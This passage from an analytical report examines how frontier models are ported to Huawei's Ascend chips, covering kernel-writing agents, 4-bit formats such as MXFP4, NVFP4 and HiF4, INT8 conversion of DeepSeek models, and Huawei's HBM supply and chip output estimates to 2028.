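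The study concludes that engineering effort costs more than the hardware, though it counts patches rather than working hours. That effort is a serious burden for a university team, but twelve patches and a watchdog would be a minor one for a company or state agency that had obtained a frontier model. Lower throughput would matter more to such an operator, because it would need more chips for the same work.

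### Open source and a more familiar chip

Huawei has responded partly by opening up its software. Xu promised that by the end of 2025 Huawei would open the interfaces to the compiler and virtual instruction set in CANN for the 910B and 910C, and the full source code for the rest. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) gave September as the date for the kernel library and December for Ascend C, the language in which developers write kernels. GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported in February that the work was done. Huawei has since gone further by opening the intermediate language on which the compiler is built, which it presented with Triton-Ascend in August 2026, according to Singh's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. Triton-Ascend compiles Triton kernels for Huawei's chips, so it should spare some developers the kind of rebuilding that Intern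 Lumina U2 needed.

Yu's team could patch the plugin because it had the source code. A team that knows Ascend C well could in principle use the kernels' source code to track down the memory errors too. But the study came out more than six months after Huawei's deadline, so opening the code had not eliminated such faults.

Huawei has also made its newer chips more like Nvidia's. On the 910, programmers write instructions that act on a whole block of numbers at once, an approach called SIMD. In CUDA, programmers write what a single thread should do, and the GPU runs thousands of threads, each of which can read from a different place in memory. This approach is called SIMT, and the Ascend 950 supports both. According to *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each of the 950's vector cores, which handle non-matrix arithmetic, runs up to 2,048 threads in groups of 32, the same group size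 as on Nvidia's GPUs. Developers can write kernels for the 950 in a style close to CUDA's.

The new style suits operators that access memory irregularly, such as those that look up scattered entries or find the highest scores. The matrix unit still uses the same basic instructions as the 910B's, so kernels for matrix multiplication remain specific to Ascend. Data layout also matters less on the 950. According to Gao and colleagues, the 910B2 moves data at full speed only when each row is a multiple of 512 bytes long. Xu says the 950 accesses memory in units of 128 bytes.

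BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that large Chinese technology firms had been reluctant to buy the 910C in quantity but were much happier with the 950PR, partly because it is more compatible with CUDA.

### Kernels written by AI agents

If Ascend has too few skilled kernel writers, AI could write some of the kernels. Language models were bad at this at first. Pan and colleagues cite tests in which models produced a working Ascend C kernel on the first try at most 2.1% of the time, compared with 44% to 53% for CUDA. *AscendCraft* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a lack of public examples for models to learn from and to strict rules about memory alignment and timing.

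Agents are much better at writing kernels when they can look up expert notes, run their code and try again. In *AgenticCANN* (2026), such notes raised the share of simple kernels that agents could produce from 57% to 86%, but the agents produced only 56% of the kernels that combine several operators.

By October 2026 Huawei's system CAKE had produced working kernels on the 950PR for all 53 operators in CANN Bench, a benchmark Huawei also built. The kernels passed all 1,060 public test cases and 98.3% of 4,240 hidden ones, and ran on average a third faster than the benchmark's baseline. On the eight hardest operators, which include a form of sparse attention, they passed 95% of the hidden cases. Pan and colleagues count the best result for each operator across several versions of the benchmark, so a single attempt would probably do worse.

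A harder case, on the older chips, was Engram, a recent DeepSeek design for which Huawei had no optimised kernel. The agents wrote one and cut its running time by 47% over 20 rounds, using 1,037 calls to a language model. It still took on average about 12.6 times the theoretical minimum. The first version the team submitted for official grading failed 12 of 20 test cases. The agents had developed it on a 910B, and on the grader's 910C its two parts no longer used the same memory layout. The agents fixed this in the last round.

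Agents have ported whole programs as well. In *TrainBridge* (2026), a tool called Kerminal started from GPU code and made the first working versions of five training programs on the 910C. These were small jobs that ran on one to eight chips, far below the scale of frontier training.

Most of Yu's patches went into ordinary Python files rather than kernels. Language models were trained on far more Python than Ascend C, so this part of a port should be easier for them. *LiveCANNBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 400 tasks drawn from real CANN code, and many are closer to this kind of repair than to writing a single kernel. Any estimate of the weeks agents would save on a port like Yu's is still a guess, because Pan and colleagues report pass rates and running times rather than engineers' hours.

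## Converting low-precision models to run on Ascend chips

Even with working kernels and a patched serving program, a chip can't run a model directly if it can't multiply numbers in the format the developer used. DeepSeek released R1 in FP8, an 8-bit format that Huawei's 910C doesn't support, and V4 with most of its weights in a 4-bit format. An operator has to convert such weights into a format the chip supports, and a poor conversion can ruin the model.

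### How a chip stores a number

A computer stores a fractional number in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, some digits (the mantissa) and a power of two that sets the size (the exponent). BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. This gives it a range from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, but only two or three significant digits. The usual version of FP8 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, so it is less precise and cannot represent values above 448.

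INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, so it needs a scale to represent a weight like 0.037. If a row of weights has a scale of 0.001, the chip stores 0.037 as 37, multiplies whole numbers and applies the scale to the result.

INT8's levels are evenly spaced, while those of a floating-point format are closer together near zero. Between −1 and 1, a suitably scaled INT8 has 256 levels and FP8 has 113, according to *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, a Huawei study (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026). In the study's tests on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, INT8 preserved the weights and the KV cache better than FP8 did, but FP8 was better for activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. A few activations are far larger than the rest, and in INT8 a single outlier requires a scale so large that only a few levels are left for the other values.

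Four bits allow only 16 patterns. In the two most common 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, a number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. One scale for a whole row would be too imprecise, so these formats divide each row into small blocks and store a scale for each.

If the largest weight in an MXFP4 block is 0.045, the block's scale, which must be a power of two, is 1/128. Dividing by the scale turns 0.045 into 5.76, which rounds to 6. A weight of 0.010 becomes 1.28 and rounds to 1.5, which represents 0.0117. A weight of 0.001 rounds to zero. If the block also held a weight of 0.45, the scale would rise to 1/16, and every weight below about 0.016 would round to zero. With smaller blocks, an outlier affects fewer weights, but more scales are needed.

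### Three 4-bit formats

Huawei has designed its own 4-bit format, HiF4. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) compares it with the other two.

| Format | Block size | Scaling | Bits per value | Squared rounding error (HiF4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, an open industry standard | 32 | One 8-bit power of two per block | 4.25 | 1.89 |
| NVFP4, from Nvidia | 16 | One 8-bit floating-point number per block, and one 32-bit number for the whole matrix | 4.5 | 1.32 |
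| HiF4, from Huawei | 64 | One 8-bit floating-point number per block, and 24 single bits for groups within it | 4.5 | 1 |

MXFP4 shares an 8-bit scale among 32 numbers, which adds a quarter of a bit to each, while NVFP4 shares one among 16, which adds half a bit. NVFP4's scale doesn't have to be a power of two, so the largest number in a block can be scaled almost exactly to 6, which lets the block use the full range of available values.

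HiF4 starts from evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.75, in steps of 0.25. Each group of eight numbers has an extra bit that can double them all, and each group of four has another that can double them again. A block of 64 needs 8 bits for its main scale, 8 for the groups of eight and 16 for the groups of four, or 32 in all. The groups let small numbers keep some detail even when there is a large one elsewhere in the block.

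NVFP4's main weakness is that its block scales cover a narrow range, so it usually needs the extra scale for the whole matrix. When Luo, Huang and colleagues left that scale out, the average score of Mistral-7B, a small model, fell from 73.5% to 32.7%, close to what guessing would score. The error figures in the table come from a test that HiF4's own designers ran on random bell-curve data.

### What the formats save

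DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion weights. In BF16 they would take up 3.2 TB and need at least 25 910C chips, which have 128 GB of memory each. In an 8-bit format they would take up 1.6 TB and need 13 chips. In MXFP4 they would take up 0.85 TB and need seven. In NVFP4 or HiF4 they would take up 0.9 TB, slightly more than seven chips can hold, and need eight. These counts exclude the KV cache. The actual V4-Pro is somewhat larger than 0.85 TB because DeepSeek uses 4 bits only for the experts' weights and keeps the rest at higher precision.

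Smaller weights also speed up decode, since the chips read less data per token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token. For a single user, each 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth therefore allows at most 82 tokens per second with 8-bit weights and 154 with 4.25-bit weights.

### R1: from FP8 to INT8

The Huawei and SiliconFlow engineers who served R1 on CloudMatrix384 converted it to INT8 without retraining. They used INT8 for the large matrix multiplications in attention and the experts, because these take most of the time. They kept some normalisation layers and routing steps at 16 or 32 bits, because these are sensitive to rounding and take little time to run.

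For each matrix, the engineers then searched for the scaling factor that kept the rounded result closest to the original. Multiplying the weights by a factor and dividing the activations by the same factor leaves the exact product unchanged but changes how much precision each loses to rounding. Where extreme values remained, the engineers applied transformations that spread them more evenly, again without changing what the layer computes.

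Each output channel of a weight matrix has its own fixed scale. The software calculates a scale for each token's activations while the model runs, because the activations aren't known in advance. The engineers also capped the largest weights in each small block at a level that minimised the error, and added correction terms to offset some of the remaining error.

The converted model scored lower than DeepSeek's own service on 11 of 16 benchmarks and higher on five. The differences ranged from a drop of 0.73 points on a Chinese test of factual questions to a gain of 2.13 points on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Rounding shouldn't make a model better at exams, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that takes long reasoning, the INT8 model averaged 79.0% over 32 attempts, compared with 78.1% for DeepSeek's service. The benchmarks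 covered knowledge, code and mathematics, but not tasks that keep an agent working for hours, where errors have more chances to build up.

### V4: training a model to tolerate 4 bits

DeepSeek prepared V4 for 4-bit weights during post-training, using a method called quantization-aware training, which it describes in its report on the model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The training program keeps a 32-bit copy of each expert weight. At every step it rounds the copy to MXFP4, expands the result to FP8 and runs the model with that. It then applies the resulting corrections to the 32-bit copy. Because the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, training pushes it towards weights that work well after rounding.

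Converting V4's weights from MXFP4 to FP8 loses no information. DeepSeek's FP8 format has one scale for each square of 128 by 128 weights, while MXFP4 has one for every 32 weights. But FP8 has two more exponent bits, which can encode the differences between the small blocks' scales. If one block has a scale of 1 and its neighbour 1/16, the software can use a scale of 1 for both and store the neighbour's 6 as 0.375, which FP8 represents exactly. This works as long as the scales within a square don't differ too much, and DeepSeek checked that V4's don't. It could therefore reuse its FP8 training software unchanged.

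A chip without 4-bit arithmetic can still benefit from V4's format. It stores and reads the expert weights in MXFP4, then expands each block just before multiplying. A chip with FP8 arithmetic can expand the weights to FP8. The 910C can expand them exactly to BF16, or convert them to INT8 for faster arithmetic. In each case, the weights take up about half the memory of 8-bit ones, and decoding for a few users can be almost twice as fast.

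With 4-bit storage, the chip still does as many multiplications as before, at its 8-bit or 16-bit speed, and must also expand the weights. In the batch formula, the reading time falls by almost half and the arithmetic time stays the same. With INT8 arithmetic, the 910C would therefore reach its arithmetic limit at a batch of about 125, down from 235. In larger batches, and in prefill, 4-bit storage saves memory but hardly any time.

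Even 4-bit arithmetic wouldn't help much with V4's experts, because their weights have 4 bits but their activations have 8. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, existing hardware multiplies 4-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently. The exception is a small part of V4's sparse attention that picks which earlier tokens to read, where both numbers being multiplied have 4 bits.

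Huawei has said that all its supernodes, including those built on the 910C, can run V4, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. But an operator does not automatically get the memory saving from storing the model's experts in MXFP4. Yu's team kept its V4-Flash judge in 8 bits, which made it roughly twice as large as it would have been with MXFP4 experts.

### Models that nobody trained for 4 bits

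Someone who obtained another developer's weights could not count on this kind of preparation. Weights in NVFP4 would also be awkward to convert, because the format's scales are not powers of two and its values generally don't fit into FP8 without further rounding. An exact conversion requires a 16-bit format.

In February 2026, researchers at Wuhan University and Huawei tested the effect of rounding trained reasoning models to fewer bits on the Ascend 910B (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs*). They used Alibaba's QwQ-32B and three small models distilled from R1. The table gives average scores over five tests of mathematics, science and coding. "Throughout" means that weights, activations and KV cache all had the stated number of bits.

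| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit throughout | 4-bit weights only | 4-bit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 50.9 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 11.6 |
| R1 distilled, 7 billion | 62.9 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 37.1 |
| R1 distilled, 14 billion | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 32.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 64.8 |

(The paper prints 81.3 as QwQ-32B's 16-bit average, but the five scores it lists average 77.8.)

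Models with 7 billion or more weights lost almost no accuracy with 8-bit numbers, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. With 4-bit weights and activations, the distilled models did very badly on long reasoning, and the 7B model often repeated itself without finishing its answer.

Part of the trouble came from the Ascend chips. FlatQuant, the 4-bit method, tunes its settings for each layer before the model is used. On a faster device that the paper doesn't name, the tuning went smoothly and Llama-3-8B lost 2 points on a set of short questions. With the same settings on the 910B, tuning was erratic and the model lost 44 points. Adjusting the procedure layer by layer cut the loss to 6 points. Luo, Zhu and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in how the chips carry out individual operations. An operator with a few Nvidia chips might avoid the problem by tuning the model on those,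 though the study didn't try this.

The researchers simulated most of these formats by rounding the numbers and then computing at higher precision. When they ran the 7B model with real INT8 arithmetic, it took 37% to 95% longer than the original 16-bit model, depending on the benchmark. They think converting activations and cache entries on the fly took up the time that faster multiplication saved. Huawei's engineers got much better results running R1 in INT8 with kernels written for that purpose.

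FlatQuant rounds to plain integers, which work badly at 4 bits, so the collapse doesn't show how well block formats would work. Zhao and colleagues tested block formats on Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights and activations, again in simulation. Plain 4-bit integers cut the model's average score by 72%, compared with 10% for MXFP4, 3.5% for HiF4 and 2.9% for NVFP4. With SVDQuant, a method that handles the outliers separately, the loss fell to 6.5% for MXFP4 and 2% for the other two block formats. On Huawei's openPangu-7B, HiF4 did better than NVFP4, and MXFP4 was again the worst of the three.

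Frontier models are far larger and may tolerate rounding better, but this varies from model to model. In simulations by Luo, Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, averaged 85.4% on ten benchmarks in BF16, 85.2% in NVFP4 and 86.4% in HiF4. NVFP4 did more harm to LongCat, a model with 560 billion weights from the Chinese company Meituan. It cut LongCat's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59% to 39%, while HiF4 cut it by about a point. The researchers did not test MXFP4 on either model.

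### Pre-training in 4 bits

If 4-bit arithmetic worked for pre-training, it could ease China's shortage of computing power. Pre-training in 4-bit is harder than inference because it also involves rounding the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. Many gradients are tiny, and rounding can turn them into zero or shift them consistently in one direction. These errors add up over thousands of steps.

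In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the three formats on a Huawei cluster of 512 Ascend 910B3 chips. They trained openPangu-1B, Llama3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-MoE-30B on 50 billion tokens each, using 4-bit numbers for most of the matrix arithmetic. They then measured how much higher the loss, or prediction error, was than in an otherwise identical BF16 run.

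On the 1B model, HiF4's final loss was 1.55% above BF16's without any stabilising techniques. MXFP4's was 1.79% above with three: random rounding of gradients, a transform that spreads outliers across many numbers, and scales chosen so that no value exceeds the format's range. NVFP4's was 2.00% above with only one, its scale for the whole matrix, and training failed without it.

These three figures overstate HiF4's advantage, because NVFP4 normally includes the matrix scale and does better with additional techniques. When each format had its best set of techniques, the gaps were 1.19% for HiF4, 1.27% for NVFP4 and 1.79% for MXFP4. On Llama3-8B they were 0.85%, 0.99% and 1.44%. Taghian and colleagues accept that the difference between HiF4 and NVFP4 is too small to distinguish from chance. Their stronger finding is that HiF4 needs only one stabilising technique, which matters because each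 technique adds higher-precision computation.

The 910B3 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the researchers rounded every number to 4 bits and then multiplied in BF16. This reproduces the rounding errors of a real 4-bit chip but doesn't measure its speed. The runs were also short, at 50 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, 660 times as many. They could have missed the instability that Nvidia's researchers have seen late in long 4-bit runs.

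4-bit training may not narrow the gap with Nvidia, even if it works at scale. Nvidia's B300 gains more speed from the move to 4 bits than the 950DT does, so its rated speed per chip would go from 4.5 times the 950DT's to almost seven times.

### What the Ascend 950 can multiply

Taghian and colleagues at Huawei write that no Ascend chip yet supports the 4-bit formats HiF4 or MXFP4 natively. But Huawei advertises MXFP4 speeds for the Ascend 950PR, which it already sells in its Atlas 350 card.

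The researchers are almost certainly right about HiF4. Xu promised the format for the Ascend 960, which isn't out yet. One list in his keynote includes HiF4 among the formats of Huawei's newer chips "starting with the Ascend 950", but that list covers several generations of chips.

The evidence on MXFP4 favours the product documents. *Ascend 910*, an online reference page, cites a Huawei white paper that gives separate MXFP4 speeds for two versions of the 950PR. The full version has 32 cores and is rated at 1.78 petaflops. The version in the Atlas 350 has 28 cores, which explains the lower speed and smaller memory reported for that card. The *Release Notes* for vLLM Ascend, Huawei's serving plugin, also list MXFP4 support for the 950. The researchers ran everything on the older 910B3 and may have made their statement before they had access to the new chip. In their list of limitations, they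 say only that HiF4 has no hardware support. The white paper gives rated speeds, so it remains uncertain how fast the 950 runs a real 4-bit model.

The plugin's MXFP4 mode combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, as V4's experts do. If the 950 handles this combination as other current hardware does, it will run those experts at its 8-bit speed, about half the advertised 4-bit speed. To reach the 4-bit speed, an operator would have to round the activations to MXFP4 as well, the step that lowered Qwen3-8B's score by up to a tenth.

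## Memory supply and yield in Huawei's 2026 production

Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2026 depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can get. HBM is fast, stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, of which half will have no HBM and only about 240,000 will use HBM made in China. The rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted its sale, or smuggled in afterwards.

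### Making HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer prints DRAM dies on a silicon wafer, etches vertical holes through them and fills the holes with copper. It then grinds the wafer to a thickness of a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts out the working dies and bonds eight or more of them into a stack. A packaging company places the finished stacks next to the processor on an interposer, a thin slab of wired silicon. Thousands of short connections carry data between the stacks and the processor far faster than circuit-board wiring could.

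Dies in an HBM stack can crack, warp or bond badly, and one bad layer can spoil the others. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026), Wang, Xie and Patel of SemiAnalysis assume that 35% of the dies that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, produces for eight-layer HBM3 pass their tests, and that 70% of the stacks built from good dies work. Together, these figures give an overall yield, or usable share of output, of about 25%. If every layer carries the same independent risk, a 70% success rate for eight layers implies about 59% for twelve, which would lower the overall yield to about 20%.

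CXMT's latest results are in the same range. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), based on two unnamed sources, puts the yield of CXMT's HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, at 20% to 30%. The market leader, SK Hynix of South Korea, gets about 70%. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Samsung has already started selling HBM4.

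CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. According to Wang and colleagues, a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns higher margins. A worldwide memory shortage has pushed DRAM prices so high that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on ordinary memory. Its listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to give HBM about 30,000 of its 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later as the government presses for it.

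### The stockpile and the smuggled memory

On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on selling advanced HBM to China, with full compliance due by the end of the month. SemiAnalysis has described the threshold inconsistently, once as anything better than HBM2E (the generation before HBM3) and once as including HBM2E itself. Buyers had anticipated the rule. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in the month between announcement and enforcement. They put China's total supply of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks.

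Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million memory stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after assembly losses. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei built about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which hold 6.1 million stacks in total. One package in five fails during assembly, so building those chips used about 7.6 million.

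Memory smuggled in during 2025 adds another 150,000 910Cs to the 2026 estimate, because it went into 2025's chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026. This is the weakest number in the estimate. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. It assumes the excess revenue came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

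According to Wang and colleagues, intermediaries in other countries mount HBM in partly assembled modules that they may legally ship to China, where companies remove the memory and package it with Chinese processors. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the two distributors had stopped after SemiAnalysis exposed them, but Wang and colleagues think other routes remained open in June 2026. According to TrendForce, this memory typically costs several times what customers outside China pay.

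Many of the 910C's processors were foreign too. US rules bar TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. But TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, that turned out to match those in Huawei's 910B. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 2 million dies were shipped to companies acting for Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimated 2.9 million, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, and expected Huawei to run out by about mid-2026. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it complied with the rules.

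### The 2026 estimate by memory source

The table groups Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips by the memory they use. The third column converts them to H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, as Epoch AI does. The last column converts them by memory bandwidth, dividing each chip's bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

| Chip and memory | Chips | H100-equivalents, arithmetic | H100-equivalents, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
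| 950PR, slower memory without HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| 910C, HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 285,000 |
| 950DT, HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 1,150,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in the same year. Each does far more arithmetic than an Ascend, and together they amount to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output in arithmetic is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and it reaches only 6% at the extremes of the estimate's confidence intervals. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's output in bandwidth is about 20 million H100-equivalents, which would put Huawei's at between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's.

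Chips with Chinese HBM account for only a seventh of Huawei's total computing power and a quarter of its memory bandwidth. An error in the smuggling estimate would change Huawei's total, but not enough to bring it near Nvidia's.

### Two versions of one chip

The shortage helps explain why the Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950DT, for decode and training, has four stacks of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR, for prefill, uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones and laptops. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities when the 950PR went into production.

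Huawei, however, calls both types of memory its own HBM (HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT). According to TrendForce, it hasn't disclosed where or how they are made. Epoch AI's evidence that the 950PR doesn't use HBM is a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the processor. The announced specifications support this reading, since the 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C, 128 GB, but half the bandwidth. The Atlas 350 card is slower still, at 1.4 TB/s, according to TrendForce.

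Slow memory does limited harm in prefill, so Huawei can save its HBM for the chips that handle decode.

The resulting mix of chips suits a serving fleet fairly well. Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1 used 256 910C chips, 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. Going by rated 8-bit speed, 144 of the 950PR chips could replace the 96 used for prefill, so an operator would need nearly equal numbers of 950PRs and 910Cs. Huawei's 2026 output is also evenly split, with 750,000 chips without HBM and 750,000 with it.

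The 950DT also comes in two memory sizes, 144 GB and 96 GB, both with 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that the smaller one has four stacks of eight layers and the larger one four stacks of twelve. A faulty stack couldn't explain the difference, since losing one of four would leave 108 GB and 3 TB/s. Eight-layer stacks are easier for CXMT to make, so Epoch AI assumes all 950DTs made in 2026 are the 96 GB version. This version can generate text as fast as the larger one but has less room for weights and KV caches.

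### Processor yield

The processor dies also have yield problems. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of them, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it makes fine patterns with several exposures on older ones. This costs more and creates more chances for error.

A simple formula shows why large dies suffer most. Suppose defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of *D* per square millimetre, and any defect ruins the die it lands on. A die with area *A* then catches *A* × *D* defects on average, and its chance of catching none is

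*Y = exp(−A × D)*

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm² and an assumed yield of 70%. That implies about one defect for every 384 mm². A 400 mm² die, roughly the size of each of the two dies in an Ascend 950, would have just over one defect on average and yield about 35%. The 910C's dies measure about 665 mm² and would yield about 18%.

More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 140 whole dies of 400 mm², of which 50 would work at this defect rate, enough for 25 chips. The same wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², of which 14 would work, enough for seven chips. By using two-fifths less silicon in each chip, Huawei got more than three times as many chips per wafer.

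Actual yield figures for SMIC are scarce. Blablová and Rahman cited reported yields below 50% for its 7-nanometre process in July 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC, but gave no die size. If 50% was the yield for the 910's large die, the defect rate would be only 0.001 per square millimetre and a 400 mm² die would yield 66%. The formula also ignores dies that Huawei can still use by switching off a damaged part. The Atlas 350 uses 28 of the 950PR's 32 cores, which may be a way of selling such dies.

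Even the lower yield would not make processors the main bottleneck. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need 2.14 million working dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, that is about 43,000 wafers over the year, or 3,600 a month, before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month by 2026, though phone chips and other AI chips also use that capacity. If the dies were as large as the 910C's, the same number of chips would take about a fifth of the 60,000.

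SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished package, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Extra wafers started in the summer therefore don't become chips until the following year.

### Other estimates

SemiAnalysis was much more pessimistic about 2026. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and wrote that Huawei could not reach even a million chips without more foreign HBM. Their 2025 figure of 805,000 chips was close to Epoch AI's 800,000.

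The two also nearly agree on the number of chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 240,000. Their totals differ because Epoch AI adds 510,000 chips with foreign HBM and 750,000 950PRs. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale, but they wrote before Huawei announced a chip that uses it only for prefill. Counting the 950PRs makes sense for an operator who pairs them with faster chips for decode.

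Some of Huawei's reported figures support Epoch AI's estimate, while others are lower. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, is itself a reported Huawei plan. The news aggregator CryptoRank reported an earlier Huawei target of 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 chips at two dies each. It also reported a goal of about 100,000 950DTs, less than a third of Epoch AI's 320,000.

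Past output is also uncertain. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips of all kinds.

### Shortages in late 2026

The 950DT figure now looks too high. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 steadily, the minimum the 950DT needs, and might skip to HBM3E. At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun producing HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters reported that several chip designers already had samples and that limited production was due within two months. Most of that memory would reach finished chips only in 2027.

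Huawei said in September that its 950-series supernodes were in commercial use at scale (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*), but their chips may be mostly 950PRs. The first 950DT cluster that ServerNews reported began operating in November. If no 950DT with Chinese HBM shipped in 2026, Huawei's total would fall by about 14% in arithmetic and 25% in bandwidth.

Buyers are already short of chips. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that the older chip had sold out too. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand. *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026), citing Reuters, says Huawei was limiting foreign deliveries because it couldn't fully meet demand at home. *Huawei shelves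 global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes the global launch as shelved, although the November cluster serves customers outside China.

Reuters reports that Huawei and three smaller Chinese makers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory grew more expensive. The three smaller makers also compete with Huawei for CXMT's HBM.

### The forecast to 2028

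Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so it models what output Huawei could sustain with Chinese HBM alone. Its wafer figures come from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT's allocation to HBM to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In the model, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers take more. The model also includes a smaller maker, XMC, which produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei.

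Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each of those rates only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month all year would give.

On this basis, Huawei makes about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under a million in 2028, when Nvidia makes nearly a hundred million. The 2028 figure is only slightly above what Huawei makes in 2026 from all its memory sources. The 2028 figure leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR, so it is not a forecast of Huawei's total sales.

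Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and what each gets out of a gigabyte of it.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei using Chinese HBM alone | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic speed per gigabyte | 2.7 times | about 9 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total arithmetic speed | about 200 times | about 100 times |
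| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Each total is the product of the rows above it, apart from rounding. In 2026 nearly all the difference comes from memory supply. By 2028 CXMT can supply far more HBM, but Nvidia has moved to chips that get much more performance from each gigabyte.

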